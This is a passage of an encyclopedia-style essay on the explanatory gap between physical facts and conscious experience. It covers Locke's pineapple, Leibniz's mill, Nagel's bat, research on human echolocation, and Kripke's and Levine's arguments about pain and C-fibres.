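# The explanatory gap: whether a physical account can convey what an experience is like

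## The question and the ideas it rests on

The explanatory gap is the apparent failure of physical facts to explain why an experience feels as it does, or why it feels like anything. A complete account of someone's brain could list every cell and signal and still seem to leave out what that person's experiences are like. The philosopher Joseph Levine coined the term in 1983, but the problem is at least three centuries old. Some philosophers take the gap as evidence that experience is something beyond the physical world, while others attribute it to how people think or talk about experience.

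Suppose someone who has never tasted pineapple reads a complete physical account of what happens in a person eating it. The account covers the sugars and acids that act on the tongue, the vapours that reach the nose from the back of the mouth, the route of the signals to the cortex, and every later effect, including the watering mouth and the words "sweet, but sharp". Most people would expect the reader to finish the account without knowing what pineapple tastes like.

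It is easy to run together four questions about this case:

- Is the eater's experience physical?
- Can physical facts explain it?
- Can anyone describe it in full?
- Can a description give the reader the knowledge that tasting gives?

The reader's ignorance of how pineapple tastes suggests that the description cannot convey what tasting does, but it does not follow that the experience is non-physical. If tasting pineapple is a process in the brain, reading about that process will not start it in the reader's brain. The philosopher BonJour, who argues against physicalism on other grounds, concedes it is reasonably plausible that a physical theory could not supply knowledge of how an experience feels from the inside even if physicalism were true.

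This ignorance also does not show that the account has failed as an explanation. A seismologist can explain an earthquake to someone who has never felt one. Whether the account explains the taste depends on whether it makes clear why this brain process should go with this taste, and someone who has eaten pineapple all their life may find that no clearer than the reader does. Even if the account explains nothing about the taste, the taste may still be physical. Scientists may not have found the explanation yet, or human beings may be unable to grasp it.

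Describing an experience fully is different from conveying what it is like. An account might state every truth about the taste of pineapple and still not give the reader what tasting it gives, if that is a skill such as recognising the flavour next time. Someone can likewise read a complete manual on swimming and still be unable to swim. People can also tell apart more flavours than they have names for, so a description might leave out detail and still give the reader a fair idea of the taste. Even an experience that was not physical might be easy to put into words, or might follow brain events so regularly that a scientist could predict it.

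### Physicalism, necessity, and P and Q

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is physical or is determined by the physical. Traffic jams are an example of the second kind. A traffic jam is not a concept in physics, but the position and speed of every car on a road determine whether there is one.

What an experience is like is how it feels to whoever has it. Philosophers also call this its phenomenal character. The functional role of a state consists of its typical causes and effects. For example, injury typically causes pain, and pain typically causes wincing, complaint and a wish for it to stop. The account of the eater's brain includes the functional role of the taste, so anyone who thinks the account omits the taste must think there is more to an experience than its functional role.

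A truth is a priori if reasoning alone can establish it once one understands the words, and a posteriori if establishing it requires observation. The distinction also applies to inferences from some truths to others. *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Socrates' mortality. That Socrates is mortal is an a posteriori truth, but anyone who knows that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man can deduce it without further observation.

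Necessity concerns how things could have been, not how anyone finds out about them. In the strict sense used in this debate, a truth is necessary if it could not have been false even under different laws of nature. The fact that pigs cannot fly like birds is probably not necessary in this sense, because other laws might have allowed them to.

Saul Kripke argued in 1972 that an identity statement, in which two expressions pick out one thing, can be both a posteriori and necessary. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, so the statement is a posteriori. On Kripke's view it is also necessary, because a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different molecular structure would not have been water. Many physicalists model their position on this example. If a certain experience is identical to a certain brain process, then neither could have occurred without the other, even though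 no one could have worked out the identity by reasoning alone.

Let P be the complete physical truth about the world, and let Q be any truth about what some experience is like, such as how pineapple tastes to a particular person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* uses a broad sense of physical knowledge, which includes physiology, all the causes and effects surrounding an experience, and even the results of psychological experiments, provided they can be stated without irreducibly mental terms. It is hard to define "physical" in a way that is both precise and fair to all sides, and most of the debate relies on this rough understanding.

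### Three gaps and two kinds of physicalism

There is an epistemic gap if knowledge of P does not yield knowledge of Q by reasoning alone. The explanatory gap concerns understanding, which deduction does not guarantee. Someone can deduce from a falling barometer and a reliable generalisation about barometers that a storm is coming, without learning why storms occur. Similarly, someone with a table that pairs brain states with familiar flavours could predict from a brain scan that a dish tastes of lemon. The table would not explain why that state goes with lemon rather than mint, or why it goes with any taste at all.

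An ontological gap would mean that experience is something over and above the physical. Arguments against physicalism commonly move from an epistemic or explanatory gap to an ontological one; the best known is Frank Jackson's 1982 case of Mary, a scientist who has never seen colours. The inference needs a further premise, because a person can lack knowledge without missing a separate fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John, who is in Amsterdam but believes that he is in Venice. John may know that John is in Amsterdam but have forgotten that he is John. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would deny that he learns a new fact about where anyone is. Whether tasting is like this is one of the main points in dispute. If it is, the reader who finally bites into a pineapple comes to know in a new way something that the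 account already contained.

Nearly all physicalists hold that the conditional "if P, then Q" is necessary, meaning that no world could match ours in every physical respect and differ in what experiences are like, but they disagree about whether it is also a priori. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists even the claim that it is necessary among the assumptions that critics have questioned.

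| View | Can reasoning alone lead from P to Q? | Could P be true and Q false? |
|---|---|---|
| A priori physicalism | Yes | No |
| A posteriori physicalism | No | No |
| Most non-physicalist views | No | Yes |

A priori physicalism, which David Chalmers calls "type A", denies that there is any lasting epistemic gap. Its defenders must explain the strong impression that the reader learns something from the first bite. They may reply that people underestimate how much one could work out from a truly complete account, or that the bite gives the reader something other than a truth. A posteriori physicalism, Chalmers's "type B", accepts the epistemic gap but denies the ontological one. Its defenders can accept that the reader learns something, but they must explain why one can't reason from P to Q if P fixes everything in the world.

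### From Locke to Farrell

The pineapple example comes from John Locke, who held at the end of the seventeenth century that no words could give anyone the fruit's taste. He reasoned that to define a word is to set out its meaning in other words, which works when an idea has parts to list. Someone who knows the colours but has never seen a rainbow can learn what one is from its shape and the order of its bands. A single colour or taste has no such parts, and comparing a new taste with familiar ones gives the listener only an approximation. Locke told of a studious blind man who boasted that he at last understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

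In a separate argument, Locke held that if we knew the particles of opium as a watchmaker knows the wheels of a watch, we could predict that it would send a man to sleep. But he thought we cannot conceive how any size, shape or motion of particles could produce a yellow colour or a sweet taste. Experience teaches us that certain motions and sensations go together, and Locke could attribute the connection only to God's choice. He thus accepted what is now called an explanatory gap, but he did not infer from it that the mind is immaterial. Duncan points out in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* that Locke left open whether God had given some suitably arranged matter the power to think. Locke also thought it a mistake to reject a view as inconceivable and adopt its opposite when the opposite is just as hard to conceive.

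In *Monadology* (1714), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that could think and feel, enlarged in proportion until one could walk into it as into a mill. A visitor would find only parts pushing on one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded, as Locke had refused to, that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts. His "perception" is wider than experience in the modern sense because it includes states that their owner is unaware of. The mill argument is therefore a precursor of the explanatory gap but not quite a statement of it.

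Scholars dispute how the argument works. *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* surveys three earlier interpretations and adds a fourth. Duncan finds two arguments in the texts of 1702 to 1704 that use the same example. One relies on Leibniz's own definition of perception as the representation of many things in something simple. Mills and brains have parts, so by this definition they cannot perceive, but no opponent would have granted the definition. The other argument, which Duncan also finds in the *Monadology*, is that matter cannot naturally think because we cannot conceive a mechanical explanation of thought. It rests on Leibniz's conviction, against Locke, that God would not build a world on arbitrary connections.

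Leibniz used the reasoning of that second argument against Newton's gravity a few lines before he applied it to the mind. He argued that matter does not naturally attract, because no one could conceive how pushes between bodies would produce attraction at a distance. He was wrong about gravity because he allowed only one kind of physical explanation. Duncan points out that this mistake does not refute the argument about the mind, since a richer physics may explain thought no better than clockwork does. But the mistake does show how unreliable it can be to judge something inexplicable.

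In *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), C. D. Broad devised a case in which more physics and better mathematics could not reveal what ammonia smells like. He was comparing two views of chemistry. On the mechanistic view, one could in theory deduce the behaviour of any compound from its particles and a few general laws, as one can predict what a clock will do from its construction. On the emergent view, one can learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying silver chloride. Broad supposed for the sake of argument that mechanism was true, and imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms and had unlimited powers of calculation. The archangel could deduce that ammonia has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen and dissolves readily in water. He could also predict what it would do to the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerves. But he could not know that any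 smell would accompany these changes, let alone the particular smell of ammonia, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

Broad concluded that the laws linking particles to smells and colours must be emergent, meaning ultimate laws discoverable only from instances. In support, he argued that we can conceive of a movement nobody has ever seen by specifying its direction and speed, but could not have formed the concept of sky-blue without seeing it, however long we had reflected on other colours. This point may also weaken his argument, because if the archangel has no concept of the smell, that alone might explain his failure to predict it, even if he knows every law. A physicalist can also deny that the archangel would be ignorant at all, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the case then ends in an impasse.

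The philosopher B. A. Farrell (1950), in *Experience*, asked what it would be like to be some other creature. He mentioned Martians and even a bat, long before Thomas Nagel made the bat famous. In Gökel's (2020) reconstruction of the argument, in *Nagel'ın Düşüncesinin Öncüleri*, a Turkish study of Nagel's precursors, physiologists and psychologists worry that their accounts omit something. They can record everything a subject says and does when faced with a red patch, and every response the subject is ready to make, yet the experience of red still seems to be missing. Farrell raised his question in order to remove this problem.

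Farrell contrasted this worry with ordinary cases of omission. If we attend only to what a man with an inscrutable face says and does, we may miss what he really feels, but he may tell us if we question him further. The subject in the laboratory has already told us that he sees a red patch and has nothing more to disclose. Farrell concluded that experience is "featureless". In his view, anything the subject picks out is a feature of the red patch or of his own bodily response to it, so there is nothing further for science to omit.

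The diagnosis depends on the inference from "the subject can pick out nothing further" to "there is nothing further". Farrell knew that people strongly resist this inference. Even when two people respond to a red object in exactly the same way, it seems sensible to ask whether it looks the same to both of them, and anyone who takes that question seriously will not accept that their matching responses settle it.

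## Nagel's bat: experience and the point of view

Farrell wondered what it would be like to be a bat and concluded that experience has no features for science to omit. Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, used the same animal to argue that every available physical account omits something. He chose bats because they are mammals, so it is hard to doubt that they have experiences, but they perceive the world very differently from us. Most bats use echolocation, or sonar. They emit rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to judge an object's distance, size, shape, motion and texture about as finely as we can by sight.

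In asking what it is like to be a bat, Nagel was not asking what a bat's life resembles, but how it is for the bat itself. His argument has four main premises:

1. An organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism.
2. To grasp what an experience is like, one must be able to take up, at least roughly, the point of view of the creature that has it.
3. Creatures with very different points of view can grasp the same physical facts.
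4. Every known way of reducing something to the physical works by leaving particular points of view behind.

Nagel concluded that no known form of reduction applies to experience. Reducing a phenomenon means showing that it is nothing more than a physical thing or process, as chemists did when they identified water with H2O.

The opening premise is close to a definition of consciousness. Nagel held that functional role cannot capture consciousness in this sense, because a description of functional roles could apply to robots that behaved like people and experienced nothing. He allowed that such robots might be impossible, since anything complex enough to behave like a person might have experiences. But he thought nobody could discover this just by analysing the concept of experience. He denied only that effects such as wincing are all there is to pain, not that pain causes them.

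### Points of view

Nagel uses "point of view" to mean a type that many individuals can share, so he was not claiming that each person's experience is private. One person with ordinary sight can know what another's view of a sunset is like, and can describe it correctly or incorrectly. Facts about experience are objective to that extent, but they are also subjective, because only someone similar enough to the person watching the sunset can fully understand the description.

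The less another creature resembles us, the harder it is to grasp what its experience is like. Nagel thought that the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth was inaccessible to him, and that his own was presumably inaccessible to that person. The difficulty is greater with bats. Someone can imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in the mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but this shows only what it would be like for a human being to behave like a bat. We can form a schematic idea of the bat's experience, for example that sonar is a kind of three-dimensional forward perception and that bats feel some version of hunger and fear, but we cannot fill in its specific character.

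Nagel explained in a footnote that his point was about forming a conception of what it is like to be a bat, not about whether we can know what it is like. He held that even forming a conception requires taking up the bat's point of view, and that someone who can do this only in part will have only a partial conception. By this standard, a reader who has eaten other fruit but never pineapple is much better placed to conceive of its taste than a creature with no sense of taste.

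Human scientists face no such obstacle in learning how a bat's brain works, and intelligent Martians might come to know more about human brains than we ever will. Nagel took this objectivity to be part of what "physical" means. A physicalist can object that if tasting pineapple is a brain process, then the same event has one description that any Martian could understand and another that only tasters can. Nagel did not rule this out, but he complained that nobody has any idea how two such different descriptions could apply to one event.

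### Why lightning reduces and experience does not

Nagel imagined a Martian scientist with no understanding of vision, who could understand lightning and rainbows as physical phenomena but could never grasp how they look to us. Humans first identified lightning by its flash, but the flash as we see it is an effect of lightning on us. The electrical discharge has other effects, which a Martian could detect by other means. Physicists likewise discovered that sound is a wave by setting aside how things sound to a listener, and they left that experience unexplained.

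Reductions like these replace a description of how something appears to our senses with one that depends less on the senses. Nagel could not see what the corresponding step would be for experience. Although an investigator can ignore how lightning looks and still be studying lightning, someone who ignores how a pain feels seems to have stopped studying the pain.

As Sundström (2002) points out in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, the argument therefore needs the further premise that what an experience is like is essential to it. The look of lightning is as inaccessible to the Martian as the bat's sonar experience is to us, yet lightning can be reduced, so one species' inability to understand another's experience is not enough to prevent a reduction. Without the further premise, what an experience is like could be just our way of identifying it, as the flash is our way of identifying lightning.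 Kind (2011) includes a similar premise in her reconstruction in *Nagel's “What Is It Like to Be a Bat” Argument against Physicalism*. The premise is hard to deny, since a pain that felt like nothing would not ordinarily count as a pain.

The premise about reduction generalises from successful cases such as water, lightning and sound, so it cannot rule out a new kind of explanation, a possibility Leibniz overlooked with gravity. Nagel himself thought that a new form of reduction might be possible in the distant future. He suggested working towards an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences to beings who could not have them.

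### The verdict on physicalism

Nagel wrote that it would be a mistake to conclude that physicalism must be false. He called physicalism "a position we cannot understand" because nobody yet has any idea how it could be true. He thus asserted an explanatory gap without inferring that experience is non-physical.

Physicalism claims that mental events are physical events, even if we do not yet know which ones. Nagel argued that this claim is less clear than it seems, because understanding the word "is" does not tell us how two very different things could be identical. He compared physicalism to the claim that matter is energy, if a philosopher before Socrates had made it. The claim would have been true, but the philosopher would have had no theory to explain how "matter" and "energy" could refer to the same thing.

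Familiar scientific identities, such as that between lightning and an electrical discharge, do not show how an experience could be a physical process. We pick out lightning by its look, which is an effect on an observer's mind. If we picked out a brain process as "pain" by its effect on the sufferer's mind, that effect would itself be an experience, which the physicalist would also have to explain.

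Nagel also thought we might have evidence for a claim we do not understand. Suppose someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe, opens it weeks later and finds a butterfly. If the safe has stayed shut, this person has reason to believe the butterfly is or was the caterpillar, without any idea how that could be. The evidence is inconclusive, because the caterpillar might have contained a tiny winged parasite that ate it and grew into the butterfly. Nagel thought we might be in this position with physicalism. The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that mental events must have physical descriptions if they have physical causes and effects, and Nagel agreed that there is some reason to believe sensations are physical processes.

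If a pain and its brain process cannot occur without each other, we must still explain why we seem able to imagine the pain without the process. Nagel suggested that we imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state that resembles pain, but imagine a brain process by putting ourselves into a state like that of seeing one. These two kinds of imagining are independent, so we can always do one without the other, and the pain and the brain process would seem separable even if they had to occur together.

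Many philosophers have read Nagel's paper as an attempt to refute physicalism. Kind remarks that most assume the argument would show physicalism to be false if it succeeded, although Nagel claimed less. As she reconstructs it, the argument's conclusion is that physicalism cannot capture all the essential facts about experience. That would make physicalism false only on the further assumption that everything physical can be captured in objective terms.

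In *A Novel Reading of Thomas Nagel's “Challenge” to Physicalism*, Tümkaya (2021) lists many commentators who cite Nagel as refuting some or all versions of physicalism, and a few, such as Tim Crane, who think he accepted it. Tümkaya agrees with the second group and quotes a 1965 article in which Nagel said that physicalism repelled him although he was persuaded of its truth. On this reading, Nagel rejects only reductive forms of physicalism and wants to revise our ordinary concepts of the mind until we can see how some weaker form could be true.

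That may be right about the 1974 paper, but it is hard to reconcile with the position Nagel (2024) now describes in a new preface to *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*. He believes consciousness shows that the physical sciences describe nature incompletely, and in his later work he looks for a form of monism that could include both mind and matter. He denies that he ever placed consciousness beyond science altogether. He thinks science should expand to include what shared observation of an external world cannot reach.

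### What a failure of imagination shows

Nagel argued that a bat's experience could have a definite character even though we cannot imagine it. He compared us to Martians who try to conceive of human experience and might fail because of the structure of their own minds. The Martians would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise that it is like to be human, and we know this because we know what it is like. Our inability to imagine a bat's experience may likewise reflect a limit of human minds.

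For the same reason, the failure is not evidence that the bat's experience is non-physical. The Martians would not be justified in concluding that about our experience either.

Nagel concluded that some facts may be permanently beyond human concepts. He pointed out that transfinite numbers would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before the mathematician Georg Cantor discovered them. In that example people only run out of time, but the human mind might be unable to form the concepts needed to understand a bat's experience, however long humanity lasted.

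The Martian case also supports a step that Kind's reconstruction makes explicit. She infers that a bat's sonar experience can be understood only from the bat's point of view, because humans can neither have nor imagine anything like it. Human failure alone would not establish this, since some third kind of creature might understand the experience. The inference is more plausible if every kind of experience would be beyond the understanding of some sufficiently different creature, as ours might be for the Martians.

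### What "subjective" means

Sundström finds three different claims behind Nagel's statements that experience is subjective:

- It is essential to every experience that there is something it is like to have it.
- A radically different creature could not understand what the experience is like.
- Nobody can observe another individual's experience from the outside.

Only the claim about different creatures is about what is hard to imagine, and the lightning example shows that this claim is not enough to support the argument.

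The claim about observation applies even between two human beings. Nagel remarked that someone who looked into his brain while he was looking at the *Mona Lisa* would find no trace of the quality of his visual experience. Sundström replies that a physicalist can deny this. If the experience is a brain state, anyone who observes the brain state observes the experience, perhaps without realising it, in the way that someone can look at liquid iron without knowing what it is. The brain state need not resemble the painting, just as a text about pink pigs need not be pink.

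Sundström suggests responding to the claim about different creatures by saying that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it is an experience of. Seeing green differs from seeing yellow, and this seems to be because the colours differ. If this is right, scientists who learned everything that a bat's experiences represent would have all the material needed to understand what it is like to be a bat. They might still be unable to imagine being one, but that would be a practical limitation, like being unable to run as a leopard does. One objection is that seeing a shape and feeling it are different experiences of the same property. Sundström answers that sight also presents colours and touch also presents pressure, which may account for the difference.

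The comparison with the leopard is open to question. A full description of how a leopard runs seems to leave out nothing about the running, but a full list of what a bat's sonar represents does seem to leave out how the sonar feels. The reply includes no independent reason to distrust that impression.

Sundström thinks that physicalists have the most trouble explaining why there is anything it is like to have an experience at all. Representing something cannot be enough, because people with blindsight, a result of certain brain injuries, can guess with remarkable accuracy about lights and movements in a part of their visual field where they say they see nothing. Rich detail does not seem necessary, since there is something it is like to see nothing but a blue expanse.

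A more promising suggestion is that the content of an experience is readily available for guiding thought and action. But suppose someone absorbed in work faintly hears a refrigerator buzzing. There seems to be something it is like to hear the buzz, although the person needs a little effort or prompting to use that information. Using one's belief that there is a cup somewhere in the building takes just as little, and there is nothing it is like to hold that belief when one is not thinking about it. A standard of availability loose enough to include the buzz may therefore include the belief too. Sundström does not claim that this problem is insoluble.

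### Whether bats have a point of view

Nagel assumed that bats have experiences. The philosopher Kathleen Akins (1993), in *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, used research on bat brains to question this. Allen-Hermanson (2015), in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, reconstructs and criticises her argument.

Akins imagined a tiny pilot inside the bat who flies it by reading dials. The dials correspond to real regions of the bat's auditory cortex and show information such as a target's direction and distance and the bat's own speed. She argued that the pilot is unnecessary, because a fairly simple control system could turn the readings directly into movements, such as a sharp upward turn when something large looms ahead. Hunting bats follow a set routine of searching, approaching and capturing. Many of their neurons respond only to particular aspects of an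 echo, and information the bat no longer needs seems to be lost at each stage. Akins inferred that sonar probably does not present the bat with a world of objects, and that the bat may therefore have no point of view. She offered this as a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, not a proof.

Allen-Hermanson objects that bats are more flexible than this. A bat that misses a moth at the last moment continues the capture or returns to the approach, apparently because it remembers what it was chasing. A bat following a fixed routine would be expected to go back to searching. When experimenters placed an obstacle in a flight corridor, bats changed their calls and flight paths, then gradually stopped reacting to it, presumably because they had learned where it was. Highly selective neurons prove little, since human neurons that respond only to edges or single frequencies also contribute to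 rich experiences.

Bats can also see. Experimenters partially deafened members of one species that uses sonar, *Myotis lucifugus*, and the bats avoided strings two millimetres thick in dim light. Allen-Hermanson therefore argues that even if sonar gave bats no conscious experience, their vision might.

The argument also depends on a theory of consciousness. On Allen-Hermanson's reading, Akins holds that conscious experience requires integrated representations that an animal can use for many purposes. Someone who rejects that theory can accept her entire account of the bat's control system and still hold that the bat feels something. The zoologist Donald Griffin, who discovered bat echolocation, noted that conscious feelings can accompany human reflexes such as sneezing.

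Even if Akins is right about bats, the argument against reduction survives, because it applies to any creature that has experiences, including human beings studied by Martians. Nagel has since called the bat "just a subsidiary step in the argument". But Akins's work shows how much physiology can reveal about an unfamiliar creature. For example, if an animal's senses do not respond to infrared light, we can infer that infrared makes no difference to what it sees.

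A companion paper, *A bat without qualities?* (Akins, 1993), discusses the intuition that science could reveal the structure of an alien experience but would have to leave out its "tone or shading". Akins argues that we cannot tell in advance what science will reveal. Nagel could agree, since his conclusion concerned only what we can conceive at present.

### Human echolocation

Nagel wrote that bat sonar does not work like any human sense, but in a footnote he mentioned blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane. He suggested that someone who knew what this was like might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

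Sighted people can echolocate too. *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?* (Schwitzgebel and Gordon, 2000) argued that echolocation is a normal part of perception and that people are often badly mistaken about their experience of it. In a later chapter, *Human Echolocation*, Schwitzgebel and Gordon describe a 1944 experiment by Michael Supa and colleagues, in which blind and sighted people walked towards a large board and signalled when they detected it. After about thirty trials, the sighted participants were about as accurate as the blind ones. When the experimenters played noise directly into the participants' ears, every participant walked into the board on every trial.

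Blind people who echolocate describe the experience in conflicting ways. Many used to report a feeling of pressure on the face, and researchers called the ability "facial vision". One of Supa's blind participants thought he was relying on sensations in his forehead and that sound only distracted him, until repeated collisions convinced him otherwise. The researcher Kells interviewed eight blind people at length and concluded that the experience is a sensation of its own kind, neither auditory nor a feeling of pressure. She described it as a sense of something present in space, or of openness and closedness. Schwitzgebel and Gordon point out that the blind mobility instructor Daniel Kish, who grew up using echoes to cycle and climb trees, does not describe it this way.

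Schwitzgebel and Gordon think that the experience is usually auditory, perhaps with a feeling of pressure. But a person can be wrong about which sense supplies the information without being wrong about how the experience feels. The man who credited his forehead may really have felt something there. Schwitzgebel admits that he is not fully confident even about his own case, although he identified the shape of a silent object by its echoes in nine trials out of ten.

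In *Human click-based echolocation*, Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021) trained 12 blind and 14 sighted people aged 21 to 79. The participants attended 20 sessions of two to three hours over ten weeks, and those with any sight wore blindfolds for the laboratory tests. In one task they stood in front of two discs, one above the other, and used mouth clicks to judge which was larger. In another they judged which of four orientations a rectangular board was in. They also navigated virtual mazes built from recorded echoes and practised in real corridors and outdoor spaces. As a control, they guessed which disc was larger before making any clicks.

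| Task | Expected from guessing | First session | Last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger disc, without clicks | 50% | At chance | At chance |
| Larger disc, with clicks | 50% | 54% | 79% |
| Orientation of the board, with clicks | 25% | 38% | 69% |

The gains on the disc task probably came from learning to use the click echoes, because scores without clicks did not improve. In the last session, sighted learners chose the larger disc 84% of the time and blind learners 74%. Norman and colleagues suggest that the sighted group may have done better because they were younger or had better hearing. They also tested blind experts who had echolocated daily for more than ten years. The three who did the disc task scored 91% from a metre away, whereas learners started at 33 centimetres and moved back only after scoring at least 90% in two consecutive sessions. Three months after the training, all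 the blind learners reported better mobility, and 83% reported greater independence and wellbeing.

Training of this kind gives people some of a bat's abilities. *6-hour Training in click-based echolocation changes practice in visual impairment professionals* (2023) lists position, shape, material and movement among the features of silent objects that people can detect with clicks, which is close to Nagel's list for bats. According to *The Flexible Action System* (2019), blind experts in echolocation may use echoes to control their walking speed and path in almost the same way that sighted people use vision.

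It is much less clear that the experience of a person trained to echolocate resembles a bat's. Even people with similar abilities describe echolocation differently, as sound, pressure or something else. Either their experiences differ or some of them describe their own experience wrongly. In both cases, we cannot infer what a bat's sonar is like for the bat from what it enables the bat to do.

The training fits Nagel's claim that one must take up a point of view to grasp what an experience is like, since any new experiences the learners had came from practice. It does not test the claim, because no comparison group tried to gain the same understanding from descriptions alone. By Nagel's standard, a skilled echolocator may have a partial conception of the bat's experience, but nobody can say how accurate it is without already knowing what the bat's experience is like.

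## What an explanation of experience would have to do

Nagel doubted that anyone yet understands how an experience could be a physical process. Physicalists often try to make sense of the idea by comparing it with scientific findings, such as the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules. Kripke argued that this comparison fails. Levine used Kripke's argument to say what a physical account of experience fails to explain.

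### Kripke on heat and pain

Kripke argued against the identity theory, the view that each type of experience is identical to a type of brain process. Its standard example was "pain is C-fibre firing". C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals, but in this debate their firing stands for whatever process turns out to accompany pain.

According to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015), identity theorists took both their own identity claims and the established scientific ones to be contingent, meaning true but possibly false had things been different. "Benjamin Franklin was the inventor of bifocals" is contingent because someone else could have invented them.

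In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) rejected the comparison with Franklin. If history had gone differently, "the inventor of bifocals" might have described another person, but the name "Benjamin Franklin" refers to the same man in any possible situation we use it to discuss. Kripke called such expressions rigid designators. A true identity statement between two rigid designators could not have been false, because nothing could fail to be itself. Kripke argued that "heat", "molecular motion", "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are all rigid, so if pain is C-fibre firing, neither could have occurred without the other.

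Yet it seems that either could have existed without the other, and identity theorists must show that this is an illusion. It also seems that heat might have turned out not to be molecular motion, and Kripke could explain that illusion. We detect heat through a sensation. Something other than molecular motion could have caused this sensation, and it would have felt like heat without being heat. Molecular motion could also have caused no sensation, in which case heat would have existed but nobody would have felt it. We mistake these possibilities for ones in which heat is not molecular motion.

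This explanation does not carry over to pain, because we detect heat through a sensation but feel pain directly. Anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, so someone who imagines that feeling without C-fibre firing is imagining pain without C-fibre firing. Similarly, if C-fibres fire and nobody feels pain, there is no pain.

Kripke also asked what God would have to do to create each phenomenon. God need only set molecules moving to create heat. Making creatures feel that motion as heat is a further task. Similarly, God need only create creatures with working C-fibres to create C-fibre firing. Making them feel the firing as pain seems to be a further task, because they might feel it as a tickle or not feel it at all. If this really is a further task, the firing and the pain are two different things.

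An identity theorist might reply that a brain event is a pain only because of its functional role, so the same event could have occurred without being a pain. Kripke thought this absurd, because it implies that the very pain someone now has could have existed without being a mental state. He did not claim to have proved the identity theory false, since its defenders might find another way to explain why pain and C-fibre firing seem separable, but he had not seen a convincing one.

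### Levine's two steps

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, accepted the contrast between heat and pain but denied that it refutes physicalism. If we can imagine pain without C-fibre firing, then reflection alone does not rule out that they are distinct, but it does not follow that they could really occur apart. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993), Levine argued that even if whatever feels like pain is pain, Kripke still needs to show that someone could have that feeling without C-fibres firing, and that its seeming possible is not enough to show this.

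Levine also considered an objection to physicalism based on Venus. People could mistake the Morning Star and the Evening Star for two objects because Venus has two properties: it appears in one place in the morning and in another in the evening. If we can take a pain and a brain state for two things, perhaps that one state must also have two properties, one of them a feel distinct from anything physical. Levine agreed that there must be two properties but thought they could be compatible with physicalism. We can think of the state as "what I am now experiencing" or as "the state that normally causes wincing", and a physicalist can accept that being thought of in one way is a different property from being thought of in the other.

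Levine thought the important difference between heat and pain was what the two identities explain. People who know no physics use "heat" to mean whatever makes mercury expand in thermometers, makes some gases rise, causes sensations of warmth, and so on. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do these things. Levine held that nothing about heat is then left to explain, because our ordinary notion of it consists entirely of this causal role.

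The same steps explain a good deal about pain. Part of our concept of pain is that it warns us of damage and makes us try to avoid it. Physiology can supply the mechanism for this functional role. A sharp piece of metal pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, which set off avoidance behaviour. But our concept of pain also includes how pain feels. Nothing about C-fibre firing seems to explain why it should feel this way rather than some other way, so identifying pain with C-fibre firing leaves the feeling as a brute fact, one with no explanation.

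Levine agreed that molecular motion does not explain why heat feels warm either, but he said this is the same problem about experience. The explanation of heat leaves aside how warmth feels, just as Nagel had said that the explanation of lightning leaves aside how it looks.

Levine's second example was vision. Let R be the full physical account of someone seeing a ripe McIntosh apple, including the wavelengths of light and the receptors that respond to them, and let G be the corresponding account for a cucumber. R does not seem to explain why the apple looks red rather than green, because we can just as easily imagine G underlying the experience of red.

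By the time Levine wrote, many physicalists were functionalists. They identified pain with a functional role that different physical systems could fill, much as different computers can run the same program. But the philosopher Ned Block had imagined the nation of China organised so that it had the functional states of someone in pain. Since we can doubt that the nation would feel anything, identifying pain with a functional state also leaves an explanatory gap.

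Farkas points out in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap* that Levine's question is contrastive. Levine asks why a process feels one way and not another. Farkas thinks this question often has an answer if we compare the feeling with the functional role rather than with the C-fibres that fill it. Pain feels unpleasant, which explains why it makes us avoid its causes, and a pleasant tickle would not fit that role nearly as well.

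The fit between feeling and role may narrow the gap for pain, but it is harder to see what role would suit the look of red better than the look of green. This fit also uses the feeling to explain the behaviour, whereas Levine wanted the physical facts to explain the feeling. Farkas distinguishes Levine's question from the question of why some physical processes come with any experience at all, and she concludes that the fit probably does not close the gap completely.

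### Aliens with D-valves

Levine also concluded that even if some identity between pain and a physical state is true, we cannot tell which one. Suppose we identify pain with C-fibre firing because the two always go together in human beings. We then meet aliens who show every sign of pain when injured but have a hydraulic nervous system, in which "D-valves" open where our C-fibres would fire. If pain is C-fibre firing, the aliens feel no pain. But pain might instead be the broader state of having either firing C-fibres or open D-valves, in which case they do feel it.

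Observations of humans fit both hypotheses equally well, because the two states always occur together in us. The aliens' behaviour does not help either, since they would wince and complain under either hypothesis. An explanation of how pain feels would settle the matter, because we would then know which properties of C-fibre firing make it painful and could check whether the opening of D-valves has them too.

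The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker proposed a principle that would exclude the broader state. In human beings, C-fibre firing alone explains the effects of pain, so on his view only C-fibre firing is a candidate. Levine objected that this assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the state that explains pain's effects also determines how pain feels. Functionalists face a similar problem, because they must say how closely an alien's functional organisation has to match ours for the alien to feel what we feel.

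Nagel assumed that bats have experiences, but if Levine is right, complete knowledge of a bat's body and behaviour might not settle even that.

### Whether the connection could be a brute fact

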